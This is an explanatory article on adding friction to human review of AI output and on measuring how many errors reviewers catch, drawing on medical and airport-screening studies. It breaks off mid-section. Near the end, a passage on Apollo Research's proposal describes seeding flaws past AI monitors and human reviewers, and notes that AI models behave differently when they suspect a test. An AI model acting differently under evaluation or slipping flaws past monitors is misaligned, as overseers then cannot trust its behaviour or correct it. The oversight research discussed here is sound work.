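# Deliberate friction in the human review of generative AI, and how well people catch its errors

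## What human review of generative AI is, and what friction adds

Human review of generative AI means that a person, the reviewer, checks an AI system's output before anyone uses it. Organisations apply it to reports, letters, summaries and computer code, and increasingly to actions that an AI system proposes to take. Reviewers miss errors, often without knowing it, so some researchers and firms now add friction, which means deliberately slowing the reviewer down where a mistake is likely or would be serious.

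An analyst at a consulting firm might have to send a client a one-page profile of a company the client may buy. The analyst gives an AI tool the company's annual report and a few news articles, and gets a draft back within a minute. The draft is well organised and reads like a colleague's work. It gives last year's revenue as €480 million, but the figure in the annual report is €408 million. It also omits that the company's largest customer is about to leave, which was in one of the articles. The analyst has read the draft once, noticed nothing wrong, and must now decide whether to send it.

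The two mistakes call for different checks. The revenue figure is a false statement, which the analyst can catch by checking it against the annual report. The missing customer is an omission, which rereading the draft will not reveal. The analyst has to know what belonged in the profile or go back to the articles to find out. Drafts can also contain fabricated sources (citations to articles, cases or reports that do not exist) and faulty reasoning, where the conclusion does not follow from correct facts, as when a draft infers from rising revenue that profit rose too. Much of this is commonly called "hallucination", which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines as inaccurate or fabricated content presented as fact. That definition leaves out omissions, so it helps to name them separately.

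If the analyst sends the draft unchanged, that is overreliance, which means accepting AI output that is wrong. The opposite failure is underreliance, which means rejecting output that is right, for instance by rewriting a correct paragraph out of general distrust.

Two tendencies contribute to overreliance. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own judgement, as when the analyst half remembers €408 million but defers to the draft. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer seen, here the AI's draft. An anchored analyst fixes the wording without considering what a profile written from scratch would have included. In UNSW BusinessThink's *In praise of friction*, Renée Richardson Gosline, a behavioural scientist at MIT, says that about 60 to 80% of people's final work mirrors the AI's suggestion. This figure, which comes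 from an interview, indicates how strongly drafts shape the final work but not how many errors remain in it, since a mostly correct draft should survive mostly intact.

### The human in the loop

People usually call an arrangement like the analyst's "human in the loop". Mitchell and colleagues use the term for any system that people take an active part in operating, by giving feedback, validating output, making decisions or labelling data. They trace the phrase to several fields that used it differently. In aviation the human was there to prevent accidents, in the debate over autonomous weapons to authorise an attack, and in machine learning to supply data for further training. A reviewer of AI drafts mainly does the first two jobs, preventing harm and giving permission.

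Organisations have three main reasons for putting someone in that position. The first is accuracy. The systems make mistakes, and the makers of commercial chatbots display notices advising users to check important information. The second is accountability. Nobody can discipline or sue a language model, so a firm that wants someone to answer for a document needs a person to approve it. The third is legal duty. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already require some human involvement in AI-driven decisions, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), though in less specific terms than the European Union's AI Act.

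Article 14 of that Act deals with human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider of such a system must design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The oversight has to match the risks, the context and the system's degree of autonomy. The provider either builds the necessary measures into the system or specifies them for the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses it. The people assigned to oversight must be able to:

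- understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the Article calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

The Article requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a remote biometric identification, such as a match between a face in a crowd and a database, before the deployer acts on it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where the law treats it as disproportionate. The Article prescribes no other specific checking step and otherwise leaves the form of oversight to providers and deployers.

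These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment known as the AI Omnibus postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, the duties start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers (Annex I), they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned. The amendment also softened a separate duty on staff training. Organisations must now support the development of "AI literacy", whereas the original text required them to do their best to ensure a sufficient level of it.

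Much everyday review falls outside Article 14. A tool that ranks job applicants probably belongs under employment, but one that writes company profiles doesn't obviously fit any of those categories. For the analyst's firm, review is therefore mostly a matter of choice and professional duty.

Where the Article does apply, its requirement on automation bias is modest. Overseers must be able to stay aware of the bias, but people can be aware of a bias and still act on it. In *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, Stackpole reports Gosline's observation that people anchor on AI content even when they know it may contain errors. Compliance is also hard to verify. *How to Test for Compliance* gives effective human oversight as a key example of a requirement that traditional testing cannot easily address. An inspector can confirm that a stop button works, but finding out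 whether the overseer will press it at the right time takes something closer to an experiment.

### The objection that people cannot do the job

The legal scholar Ben Green thinks most such rules wrongly assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of them proposed or passed laws. They included the EU's data protection regulation, which restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, and a Washington State law that allows agencies to use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review". Green found that the drafters of these policies make this assumption but rarely cite evidence for it, and most of the research suggests it is wrong.

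Green also concludes from this that if people cannot do the checking, a rule requiring it does harm, because it makes a faulty system look acceptable and gives the agency a false sense of security. When something goes wrong, the vendor and the agency can blame the official who approved the output, even though that official never had a realistic chance of catching the problem.

Green's cases are government algorithms, such as the risk scores that judges consult before deciding whether to release a defendant. A person reviewing a generative AI draft is better placed than the judge to check plain facts with a source to hand, because an analyst can look up the revenue but a judge cannot look up whether the defendant will reoffend. The rest of the draft is harder to check. Mitchell and colleagues point out that long texts and code often have no single correct answer to check against, which makes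 them harder to judge than one prediction or score. Green's second conclusion applies to generative AI with little change. If a firm reassures clients that "a person checks everything" but that person catches little, the false security is the same, and the analyst is the obvious person to blame.

Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to the agency that wants to use an algorithm. Before starting, the agency would have to justify that use in writing, show evidence that its particular form of human oversight works, and win public approval. Green does not propose removing human oversight, since that would leave governments dependent on the algorithm alone. An organisation outside government could adopt just the evidence requirement and test its reviewers before relying on them.

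There are other reasons to keep a human reviewer. AI agents, which carry out many steps on a user's behalf, can take costly or irreversible actions, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that no test before release can cover everything such an agent might do. Someone therefore has to judge its actions while it runs. Even a reviewer who catches only some errors is useful, as long as nobody else becomes less careful because the reviewer is there, for example by choosing a cheaper model or skipping an automated check. The objection is strongest when people rely on review without having measured how well it works.

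### Bainbridge and the ironies of automation

The problem is older than today's AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper about chemical plants, power stations and aircraft, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a process can make the human operator's problems worse. Designers see the operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator then has to monitor the machine and do whatever tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection.

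Bainbridge wrote that experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators who once ran the process by hand also lose skill through disuse, and then have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on the experience of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

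One of Bainbridge's ironies applies to AI review almost word for word. A company installs a machine because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it does the job well. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" because, if the computer makes decisions faster than a person can and weighs more factors, the operator can't follow them as they are made and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

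The parallel is limited because the analyst does not have to stabilise a plant within seconds and can spend an hour on one page. But a firm usually buys a drafting tool to save that hour. An analyst who has stopped writing profiles will also, in time, know less about what a good one contains, and would first show this by missing omissions in the drafts.

Bainbridge also discussed remedies. A classic way to keep operators attentive was to make them write the instrument readings in a log, but she warned that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are." Adding a step to a review process today carries the same risk that people will do the extra work without paying attention.

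### Friction as a design idea

In *Design Frictions for Mindful Interactions*, Cox, Gould and Cecchinato (2016) describe design frictions as points of difficulty in using a technology. They argue that a little friction in the right place does good, because very smooth interfaces encourage people to act without thinking. Interface designers had long tried to remove friction, and they note that standard advice treats it as a cause of frustration and lost users. They propose the "microboundary", a small obstacle before an action that gives people a brief moment to reflect. They compare it to freezing a credit card in a block of ice. The owner has to wait for the ice to melt before using the card, and by then may have decided against the purchase.

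They cite an experiment in which people copied numbers from a source into a computer. Those who read the numbers in a less legible font made fewer mistakes, with no measurable drawback in completing the task. This is a small laboratory result on a simple task, but it shows that making a task slightly harder can make people more accurate.

Gould, Chuang and colleagues (2021), in *A Special Interest Group on Designed and Engineered Friction in Interaction*, describe frictions as changes that make an interaction more taxing in some way, but they admit that the field has no clear definition and has not decided whether a friction must work to count as one. *Exploring a Behavioral Model of “Positive Friction” in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) extends the idea to AI and sorts useful friction by purpose: strengthening self-control, interrupting autopilot, prompting action, and making room for exploration.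 Friction in the review of AI output mostly serves to interrupt autopilot.

Gosline's version is the one aimed most directly at workplaces. MIT Sloan's *What is beneficial friction?* defines the term as "cognitive and procedural speed bumps" that an organisation deliberately builds into its work so that people use generative AI more responsibly and get better results. Gosline and a team at Accenture, the consulting firm, tried this by highlighting suspect passages in AI text. Friction in the review of AI output is therefore a step, mark or delay that someone adds on purpose so that a person thinks before accepting the output. Targeted friction is applied only where an error is likely or would have serious consequences.

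In practice, a step counts as friction rather than obstruction if it makes the reviewer more likely to notice an error, by enough to justify the time. A good purpose is not enough, since whoever designed Bainbridge's log had one too. A tool that marks the revenue figure and opens the matching page of the annual report could pass this test. An "Are you sure?" box before every document will probably fail it once people have seen it often enough. Gould and colleagues describe how users get so used to warning dialogs that they click through them routinely. A delay can fail if it is too long, because people turn to other work while they wait. Slow software and badly designed forms take up time without being meant to help reviewers catch errors. Cox and colleagues contrast their microboundaries with "dark patterns", designs that steer people into choices they may not want by keeping them from stopping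 to think.

Most of these authors explain friction with two terms that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made famous. System 1 is fast, automatic thinking that takes little effort, and System 2 is slow and deliberate. On this account, the analyst skims the draft in System 1, and friction prompts a switch to System 2. Gosline also applies the terms to the tools, saying that AI turns slow work like writing and editing into something fast and intuitive.

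The vocabulary is useful but simplified. People do not have two separate minds that a designer can switch between, and the speed of a judgment is a poor guide to its quality. An accountant with 20 years' experience may see at a glance that €480 million is wrong, while a novice can deliberate for ten minutes and persuade themselves that it is right. In the font experiment, the researchers inferred the switch to deliberate thinking from better accuracy rather than observing it. Slowing down also does not supply missing information. An analyst who thinks hard about the draft but never opens the news articles will not learn that the largest customer is leaving.

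## How to measure whether reviewers catch errors

An organisation can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by giving them outputs with known errors and counting how many they find. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, such a test costs more than a compliance checklist, needs people who know how to run experiments, and may give a result that holds only for the setting tested.

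### Planting errors and recording what reviewers do

The firm first writes down what counts as an error. In the company profile, €480 million instead of €408 million counts as an error, but a clumsy sentence doesn't. To cover omissions, the firm also needs a list of what a complete profile must contain. It should then grade errors by the damage they would do. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, a reviewer who fixes nine misspelt names but misses the departing customer has done badly.

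Next, someone plants errors in some of the outputs. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) describes a method in which a language model rewrites a correct answer to include a fault. The faults are a swapped entity (such as a wrong name or place), a crucial omission, a reversed cause and effect, and a reversed operator, such as "at least" for "at most". For entity swaps, the model also has to log exactly what it changed and rate how hard the change would be for a general reader to spot. A firm would want to include fabricated sources among the planted errors, and to have a person confirm that each one is an error. It also needs enough errors of each type and severity to calculate separate detection rates, since a team that catches most wrong figures may catch hardly any omissions.

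Reviewers then work through the mixture as they normally would, without knowing which outputs contain planted errors. The firm records whether they objected to each output, why, and what they changed. The reason matters because someone can reject a faulty draft over something harmless. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore separately counts "right-reason" hits, where the reviewer names the requirement that the output violates.

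Two rates come out of this:

- The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs to which reviewers object.
- The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs to which they object.

False alarms are harder to count accurately, because AI output contains errors that nobody planted. A second person has to check the objections to supposedly correct outputs and exclude the justified ones from the count.

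The detection rate alone is close to useless, because a reviewer who objects to everything scores 100%. Chen and colleagues had five language models check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Together the models caught at least 99% of the planted errors, but one of them also rejected 58% of the correct recommendations. This rose to 96% as the recommendations came with more detailed accounts of how the AI had supposedly checked them. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model that reviewed its own answers detected more errors than any other reviewer but rejected 35% of the correct answers, and accuracy did not improve significantly. A reviewer from a different model family detected fewer errors but produced the only significant gain in accuracy.

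### The EduPanel study

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, ran a test of this kind on people. EduPanel is an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing, and gives reasons. The researchers recruited 12 experts, all with a degree and teaching experience. The experts first scored 12 videos without help. In a second round, they saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated their agreement with each one from 1 to 5, and could revise their own scores.

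The researchers replaced up to three of the AI's scores per video with false ones, each at least two points from the original. They told the experts to verify the AI's scores because the AI could be wrong, but didn't tell them that any errors were planted. They excluded eight of the 34 false scores because a fair test needed errors that an expert could verify from the video and a clear consensus on the right score. Of the remaining 26, 9 were too generous and 17 too harsh. The researchers compared these with 80 unaltered scores that were within a point of a reference score.

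If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as an objection, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct scores. They caught 51% of the errors that made a score too generous and 40% of those that made it too harsh. Detection rose with the size of the error, from 29% for two-point errors to 41% for three-point errors and 55% for four-point errors. The experts failed to object to the other 45% of four-point errors, even though an error of that size turns the worst score on the five-point scale into the best, or the reverse.

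This result may not carry over to other kinds of review, because teaching quality is partly a matter of taste, and the experts agreed with each other only moderately before they saw the AI's scores. One researcher set the reference scores after reading the AI's comments, which is a weakness, although the experts' measured ability to tell planted errors from correct scores barely changed when the reference scores were set in four other ways. The experts had also formed their own view before seeing the AI's, an advantage most reviewers lack, so I would guess that 44% is somewhat higher than most reviewers would achieve on this task. But this is one small study, and it is weak evidence about the rate for, say, legal citations.

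The study also recorded whether the experts changed their own scores in response to the AI's. Each of the 12 experts saw 26 planted errors, and they changed their own score in 21% of those 312 cases. They did so almost as often (17%) when the AI's score was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their own rating. That need not be a failure in this design, because an expert whose own score was already right should keep it and disagree with the AI.

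Noticing an error in a draft without correcting it is usually a failure, as when an analyst thinks a figure of €480 million looks high but sends the profile anyway. Gaube and colleagues call noticing errors "monitoring" and correcting them "intervening", and point out that people can intervene only if they understand enough to see the need and have enough control to act. A firm should therefore record how many planted errors its reviewers question and how many are gone from the final version. If reviewers question most errors but many remain, the firm should check whether reviewers have the time and authority to fix errors before giving them more help finding them.

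### What these rates mean for 10,000 outputs

Suppose a firm's reviewers perform like the EduPanel experts and see 10,000 outputs a year, of which 2% are wrong.

| | Reviewer objects | Reviewer accepts | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong outputs | 88 | 112 | 200 |
| Correct outputs | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,068 | 8,932 | 10,000 |

The reviewers catch 88 errors and miss 112. They also question 980 correct outputs, so only about 8% of their objections are right. The share is this low, even with a false alarm rate of 10%, because there are 49 correct outputs for every wrong one. If following up an objection takes ten minutes, the firm spends 178 hours on objections, or about two hours for each error caught. Seeing so many objections come to nothing could well discourage reviewers from raising more.

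### Sensitivity and willingness to object

Suppose the firm adds a warning to every draft and the detection rate rises. Reviewers may have become better at spotting errors, or they may just be objecting more often, whether or not there is an error. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates the two. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains that the method applies wherever people have to tell two kinds of thing apart. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed using it for the oversight of AI.

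In the standard model, every output arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong outputs arouse more on average, but the two bell curves overlap. The reviewer objects whenever suspicion passes a certain threshold. The distance between the curves is the reviewer's sensitivity, d-prime (d′), and the position of the threshold is the criterion, c:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

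c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 50% gives 0, 44% gives −0.15 and 10% gives −1.28. For the firm's reviewers, d′ is −0.15 + 1.28, or about 1.1, and c is about 0.7. A d′ of 0 means they object to right and wrong outputs equally often. A positive c means they are reluctant to object. Rates of exactly 0% or 100% have no finite z, so researchers usually add 0.5 to each count of objections and 1 to each number of outputs before dividing.

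If the reviewers became more suspicious but no more perceptive, c might fall to 0 while d′ stayed the same. They would then catch 71% of the errors instead of 44%, but would question 29% of the correct outputs. Over the year they would catch about 55 more errors and raise about 1,800 more false alarms. At ten minutes per objection, each extra error caught would take nearly six hours of work. That is worthwhile if an escaped error does the firm more harm than losing six hours' work, so the best criterion depends on how harmful errors are. It also depends on how good the AI is. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) modelled people deciding whether to take AI advice, and found that a neutral criterion works best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate, while accepting advice more readily is justified when the AI is more accurate.

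A rise in d′ is a better result for friction, because reviewers can then catch more errors without raising more false alarms. If d′ rose from 1.1 to 2 and the false alarm rate stayed at 10%, reviewers would catch 76% of errors. Showing them the right page of the annual report beside the revenue figure might raise d′. A general warning seems more likely to move the criterion.

Accuracy alone can hide a shift in people's criterion, meaning how much evidence they need before saying yes. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme, some with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw the AI's recommendation needed less evidence to say yes than people who had no AI. Participants who knew more about the task did better at it,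 but their knowledge had no effect on their criterion. The task was a word puzzle rather than a search for AI errors, so the experiment gives no detection rate for reviewers. It does suggest that a firm comparing two review screens should measure reviewers' criterion as well as their accuracy.

### How many planted errors are enough

A detection rate measured with few planted errors is imprecise. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the detection rate and n is the number of planted errors. If reviewers catch 44% of 50 planted errors, the margin is about 14 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 58%. The margin is about 10 points with 100 errors, 7 with 200 and 5 with 400. Halving the margin takes four times as many errors. If the 400 errors are split evenly over four types, the margin for each type is about 10 points.

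Testing whether friction helps takes even more errors. With 50 errors reviewed the old way and 50 the new way, the margin of error on the difference is about 19 percentage points, so the firm could not tell whether a rise in the catch rate from 44% to 55% was just luck. With 400 in each group, the margin is about 7 points, which would be small enough to tell.

The formula also assumes that every test is independent, which is rarely true. If the EduPanel experts' 312 judgements were independent, the margin on their detection rate would be under 6 points. But those judgements covered only 26 different errors, and 26 independent tests would give a margin of 19 points. The real margin is probably between the two. A firm should therefore test several reviewers on many different errors, rather than show everyone the same few.

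### Planting errors in live work

A separate test session is artificial, and reviewers who know they are taking a test may try harder. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) similarly criticizes much of the research for using artificial checking tasks and proxy measures. The alternative is to plant errors in reviewers' normal work. Mitchell and colleagues call such errors "canaries" and suggest that missing one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining.

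Airports have long tested their baggage screeners with fictional threats. In threat image projection, software adds an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing the system and planned to use each screener's recorded responses to judge security teams' performance. Airports typically project threats onto 1 to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the added image.

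The best evidence that threat image projection measures how well screeners catch real threats comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025). Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport and compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more projected threats also caught more of the real items. But they caught a larger share of the projected threats than of the real ones, so a score of 90% on projected threats does not mean a screener would find 90% of real weapons.

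Buser and colleagues also worked out how many projected threats it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. About 100 per screener were enough for a rough comparison, as long as the average detection rate stayed below 90%. If the score has consequences for the individual, they recommend a more reliable one, which took about 160 to 320 projected threats. Few office reviewers would see nearly that many planted errors. An analyst who checks 20 drafts a week, with errors planted in 2% of them, would see about 20 a year. A firm can use such data to judge a team or a review process, but hardly to rank its analysts.

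A false revenue figure planted in a draft can reach a client, unlike the fictional guns used to test airport screeners, which can't get onto a plane. The firm therefore has to keep the original draft, plant the error only in a copy, and make the review tool block that copy whatever the reviewer decides. The reviewer should then check the original as a separate draft, much as the screener looks at the bag again. A log of every planted error lets someone confirm that none has left the system. Drafts that colleagues can copy out of the tool before approval are unsuitable for this test, and so are actions that an AI agent carries out as soon as they are approved.

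The reviewer also needs to know that when the tool reports that a flagged error was not planted, the error may still be real. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them that it contains no projected threat. In an office, the firm should have someone look into every such objection before dismissing it.

Planting errors also makes errors more common. The firm with 200 real errors in 10,000 outputs would double its error rate by planting 200 more. People find rare targets less often than common ones, which is partly why airports add images of threats to baggage scans. So the planted errors may improve the detection rate that the firm is trying to measure, and the rate may fall again if the firm stops. Planting a few errors all the time avoids that drop, but measuring the rate takes longer. A test session in which half the drafts are faulty would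 probably greatly overstate how often reviewers catch errors in normal work.

Unrealistic planted errors also distort the result. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected threats. About a third looked unrealistic because of visual defects or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners may learn to look for fakes instead of weapons. A planted sentence in a slightly different style, or a figure with the wrong number of decimal places, could have the same effect on reviewers of text. One remedy Buser and colleagues suggest for airports is to replace the easiest images when the average detection rate approaches 90%.

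Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a firm could later reuse the results in performance appraisals. The worry is realistic, since some airports already reward or penalise screeners for their scores. A firm can tell its reviewers in advance that it plants errors and report results only for whole teams. It can also store the results without names, which makes it harder to break a promise not to use them in appraisals. The small amount of data on each person is another reason to keep the results out of appraisals.

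Mitchell and colleagues also raise Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good once people aim for it. The simplest way to game a detection rate is to object to everything, which would show up as a high false alarm rate. Airports have trouble measuring false alarms because screeners also reject many bags for ordinary reasons, such as too much liquid, and the system at Buser's airport did not record those rejections separately. A firm can distinguish them more easily if it records why reviewers object. It is harder to deal with reviewers learning to recognise planted errors, and using fresh, realistic errors only partly solves this problem. Mitchell and colleagues think more work is needed on how best to use these methods.

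### Testing the whole chain

When AI systems produce far more than people can read, AI monitors often check the output first and pass only suspicious cases to a person. The reviewer's detection rate can then greatly overstate the share of errors that the whole process catches. If the monitors pass on half of all errors and the reviewers catch 80% of those, the whole process catches only 40%.

In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose testing AI monitors and human reviewers together. The report concerns AI developers that use AI agents for their own research, where people see only a tiny fraction of what the agents do. The developer would plant flaws throughout the agents' activity, such as a code change with a hidden security hole, and measure the share that gets past both the monitors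 and the people. This share includes flaws in places that the monitors do not cover, which a test of the reviewers alone would leave out. If the developer also records where each flaw got through, it can see whether to improve the monitors or the human review.

US regulators already require comparable tests in other fields. Besides airport screening, Pistillo and colleagues cite clinical laboratories, which must process samples whose results the regulator knows but has not disclosed. Apollo has seeded failures to test AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but Pistillo and colleagues found no comparable public test of the people who review what those monitors flag. They also caution that such tests probably overstate real detection, because both people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. If reviewers miss 60% of seeded flaws, the developer should assume they miss at least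 that share of real ones.

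## How many errors reviewers catch

In the experiments that come closest to ordinary review of AI drafts, reviewers missed more than half of the errors. Most of this evidence is from medicine, where researchers have given physicians faulty drafts and recorded what they did. In law, hundreds of documented errors got past lawyers and several got past judges, but there is no detection rate. The experiments on computer code and general reasoning are less like office work.

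### Patient messages

Patients in the United States can write to their doctor through an online portal, and more than 100 health systems now use generative AI to help doctors reply, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The AI drafts an answer, which the doctor edits if necessary and then sends.

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of review in a simulation, summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore-Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the replies contained errors. The researchers checked whether the physicians' edits removed the errors before the replies were "sent".

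The 20 physicians missed an average of 66.6% of the four faulty drafts. Only one fixed all four, and the other 19 each sent at least one error to a fictitious patient.

One error was a misspelt medication name and another was outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccination. The other two were more dangerous. One reply overlooked signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error. Medical Economics reports that only five flagged the reply about the child, which was no better than average for the four errors, even though this one could have been fatal.

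For each faulty draft, between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent it without changing a word. Since at least 65% missed the error, at least 20% of the physicians must have edited the draft but left the error in. An organisation that treats an edit as proof of careful review would have counted those physicians as careful reviewers.

The study's main weakness is its small size, since all 20 physicians saw the same four errors and four others might have produced a quite different rate. The setting was also artificial. The physicians did not know the patients, though in practice they often would, and carelessness could not harm anyone. On the other hand, more than a fifth of the drafts contained errors, which may have helped the physicians catch them, because people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare.

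### Diagnosis with wrong suggestions

Training is an obvious remedy for results like these. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial by Qazi and colleagues, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had already completed 20 hours of training. The training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

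The trial ran from June to August 2025. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o and the usual reference material. Half the physicians were randomly assigned error-free suggestions. For the other half, the researchers put errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group a participant was in scored the answers, giving credit for the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

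Physicians who received error-free suggestions scored 84.9% on average, and those who received some wrong suggestions scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 20. The gap was similar for physicians' top-ranked diagnosis, which was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

These averages understate the harm in the cases where the AI was wrong, because they include three cases where it was right. If the second group did as well as the first on those three, it would have ranked the right diagnosis first in only about 62% of the others, a fall of nearly 30 points.

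Still, 62% is well above the rate at which Biro's physicians fixed faulty drafts. One likely reason is that Biro's physicians started from a finished reply, while these physicians had to make their own diagnosis. They also didn't have to look at the AI's suggestion. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so some of the right answers probably came from physicians who never saw the wrong suggestion. The 62% is therefore not a detection rate, and it probably overstates how well physicians resisted wrong suggestions they had read.

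In the trial, 20 hours of training did not make physicians immune to wrong suggestions. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it. To find out, researchers would have to give the same wrong suggestions to physicians without training. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), the announcement of a talk on this research, describes an earlier randomised trial in which AI training improved diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 points. That is a large benefit, but learning to get good answers from a chatbot does not necessarily teach a physician to notice bad ones. An organisation can reasonably train its reviewers, but it should then measure what they catch to check whether the training worked. The same group has since run a trial of a behavioural nudge with 72 AI-trained physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic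 Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

The six cases were fictitious, and half of the second group's suggestions were wrong, so physicians might be worse at resisting rare errors in real practice than they were in the trial.

### What AI scribes leave for clinicians to catch

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician then checks and signs. The harm from a weak review depends partly on how many errors the drafts contain. For *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and counted the errors in the 565 notes they collected, most of them in August 2026. The consultations were recorded UK primary care visits with actors as patients, US outpatient visits, and scenarios the researchers wrote.

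An AI model searched every note for errors in 12 separate passes, 11 of them aimed at a particular kind of error. Two models from different developers then tried to refute the 5,898 candidates that the first model had rated important, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings. Some of these describe the same mistake, so the number of distinct errors is lower.

At least one finding remained in 31.3% of the notes. The share ranged from 21% to 42% across the three products, but Fox and colleagues do not rank them, partly because one product received transcripts while the other two received audio. No product had access to a patient record, which could have prevented some of the invented names and dates. Without those two categories, the overall share falls to 24.8%.

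Many of the errors would be easy to miss. One note halved the dose of paracetamol that the doctor had specified. Another replaced Cetraben, a skin cream, with the antihistamine cetirizine. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Notes from two of the products described physical examinations for consultations that took place by telephone.

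The error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. When Fox and colleagues gave the checking models a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, the share of candidate errors that the models upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. The share of errors that reviewers catch likewise depends on which errors they were supposed to catch.

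Two clinicians checked samples of the findings without knowing which ones the models had upheld. They confirmed 32 of 33, but they also judged that every candidate the models had rejected in those samples was a genuine error. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether nearly all the findings were real or whether clinicians asked to check a reported error tend to agree with the report. The second possibility would be a form of overreliance by the clinicians themselves.

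The study did not test how many errors clinicians catch before signing notes. If 31% of notes contain an error and clinicians fix a third of those notes, as Biro's physicians did with faulty messages, about 21 in every 100 signed notes would still contain one. The real figure could be much lower, because a clinician who was in the consultation can remember what the patient said.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports what clinicians find when they have that advantage. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and formally assessed 356 of them, usually within hours of the visit. The survey covered each type of error separately, including the omission of anything the physician would have put in the note.

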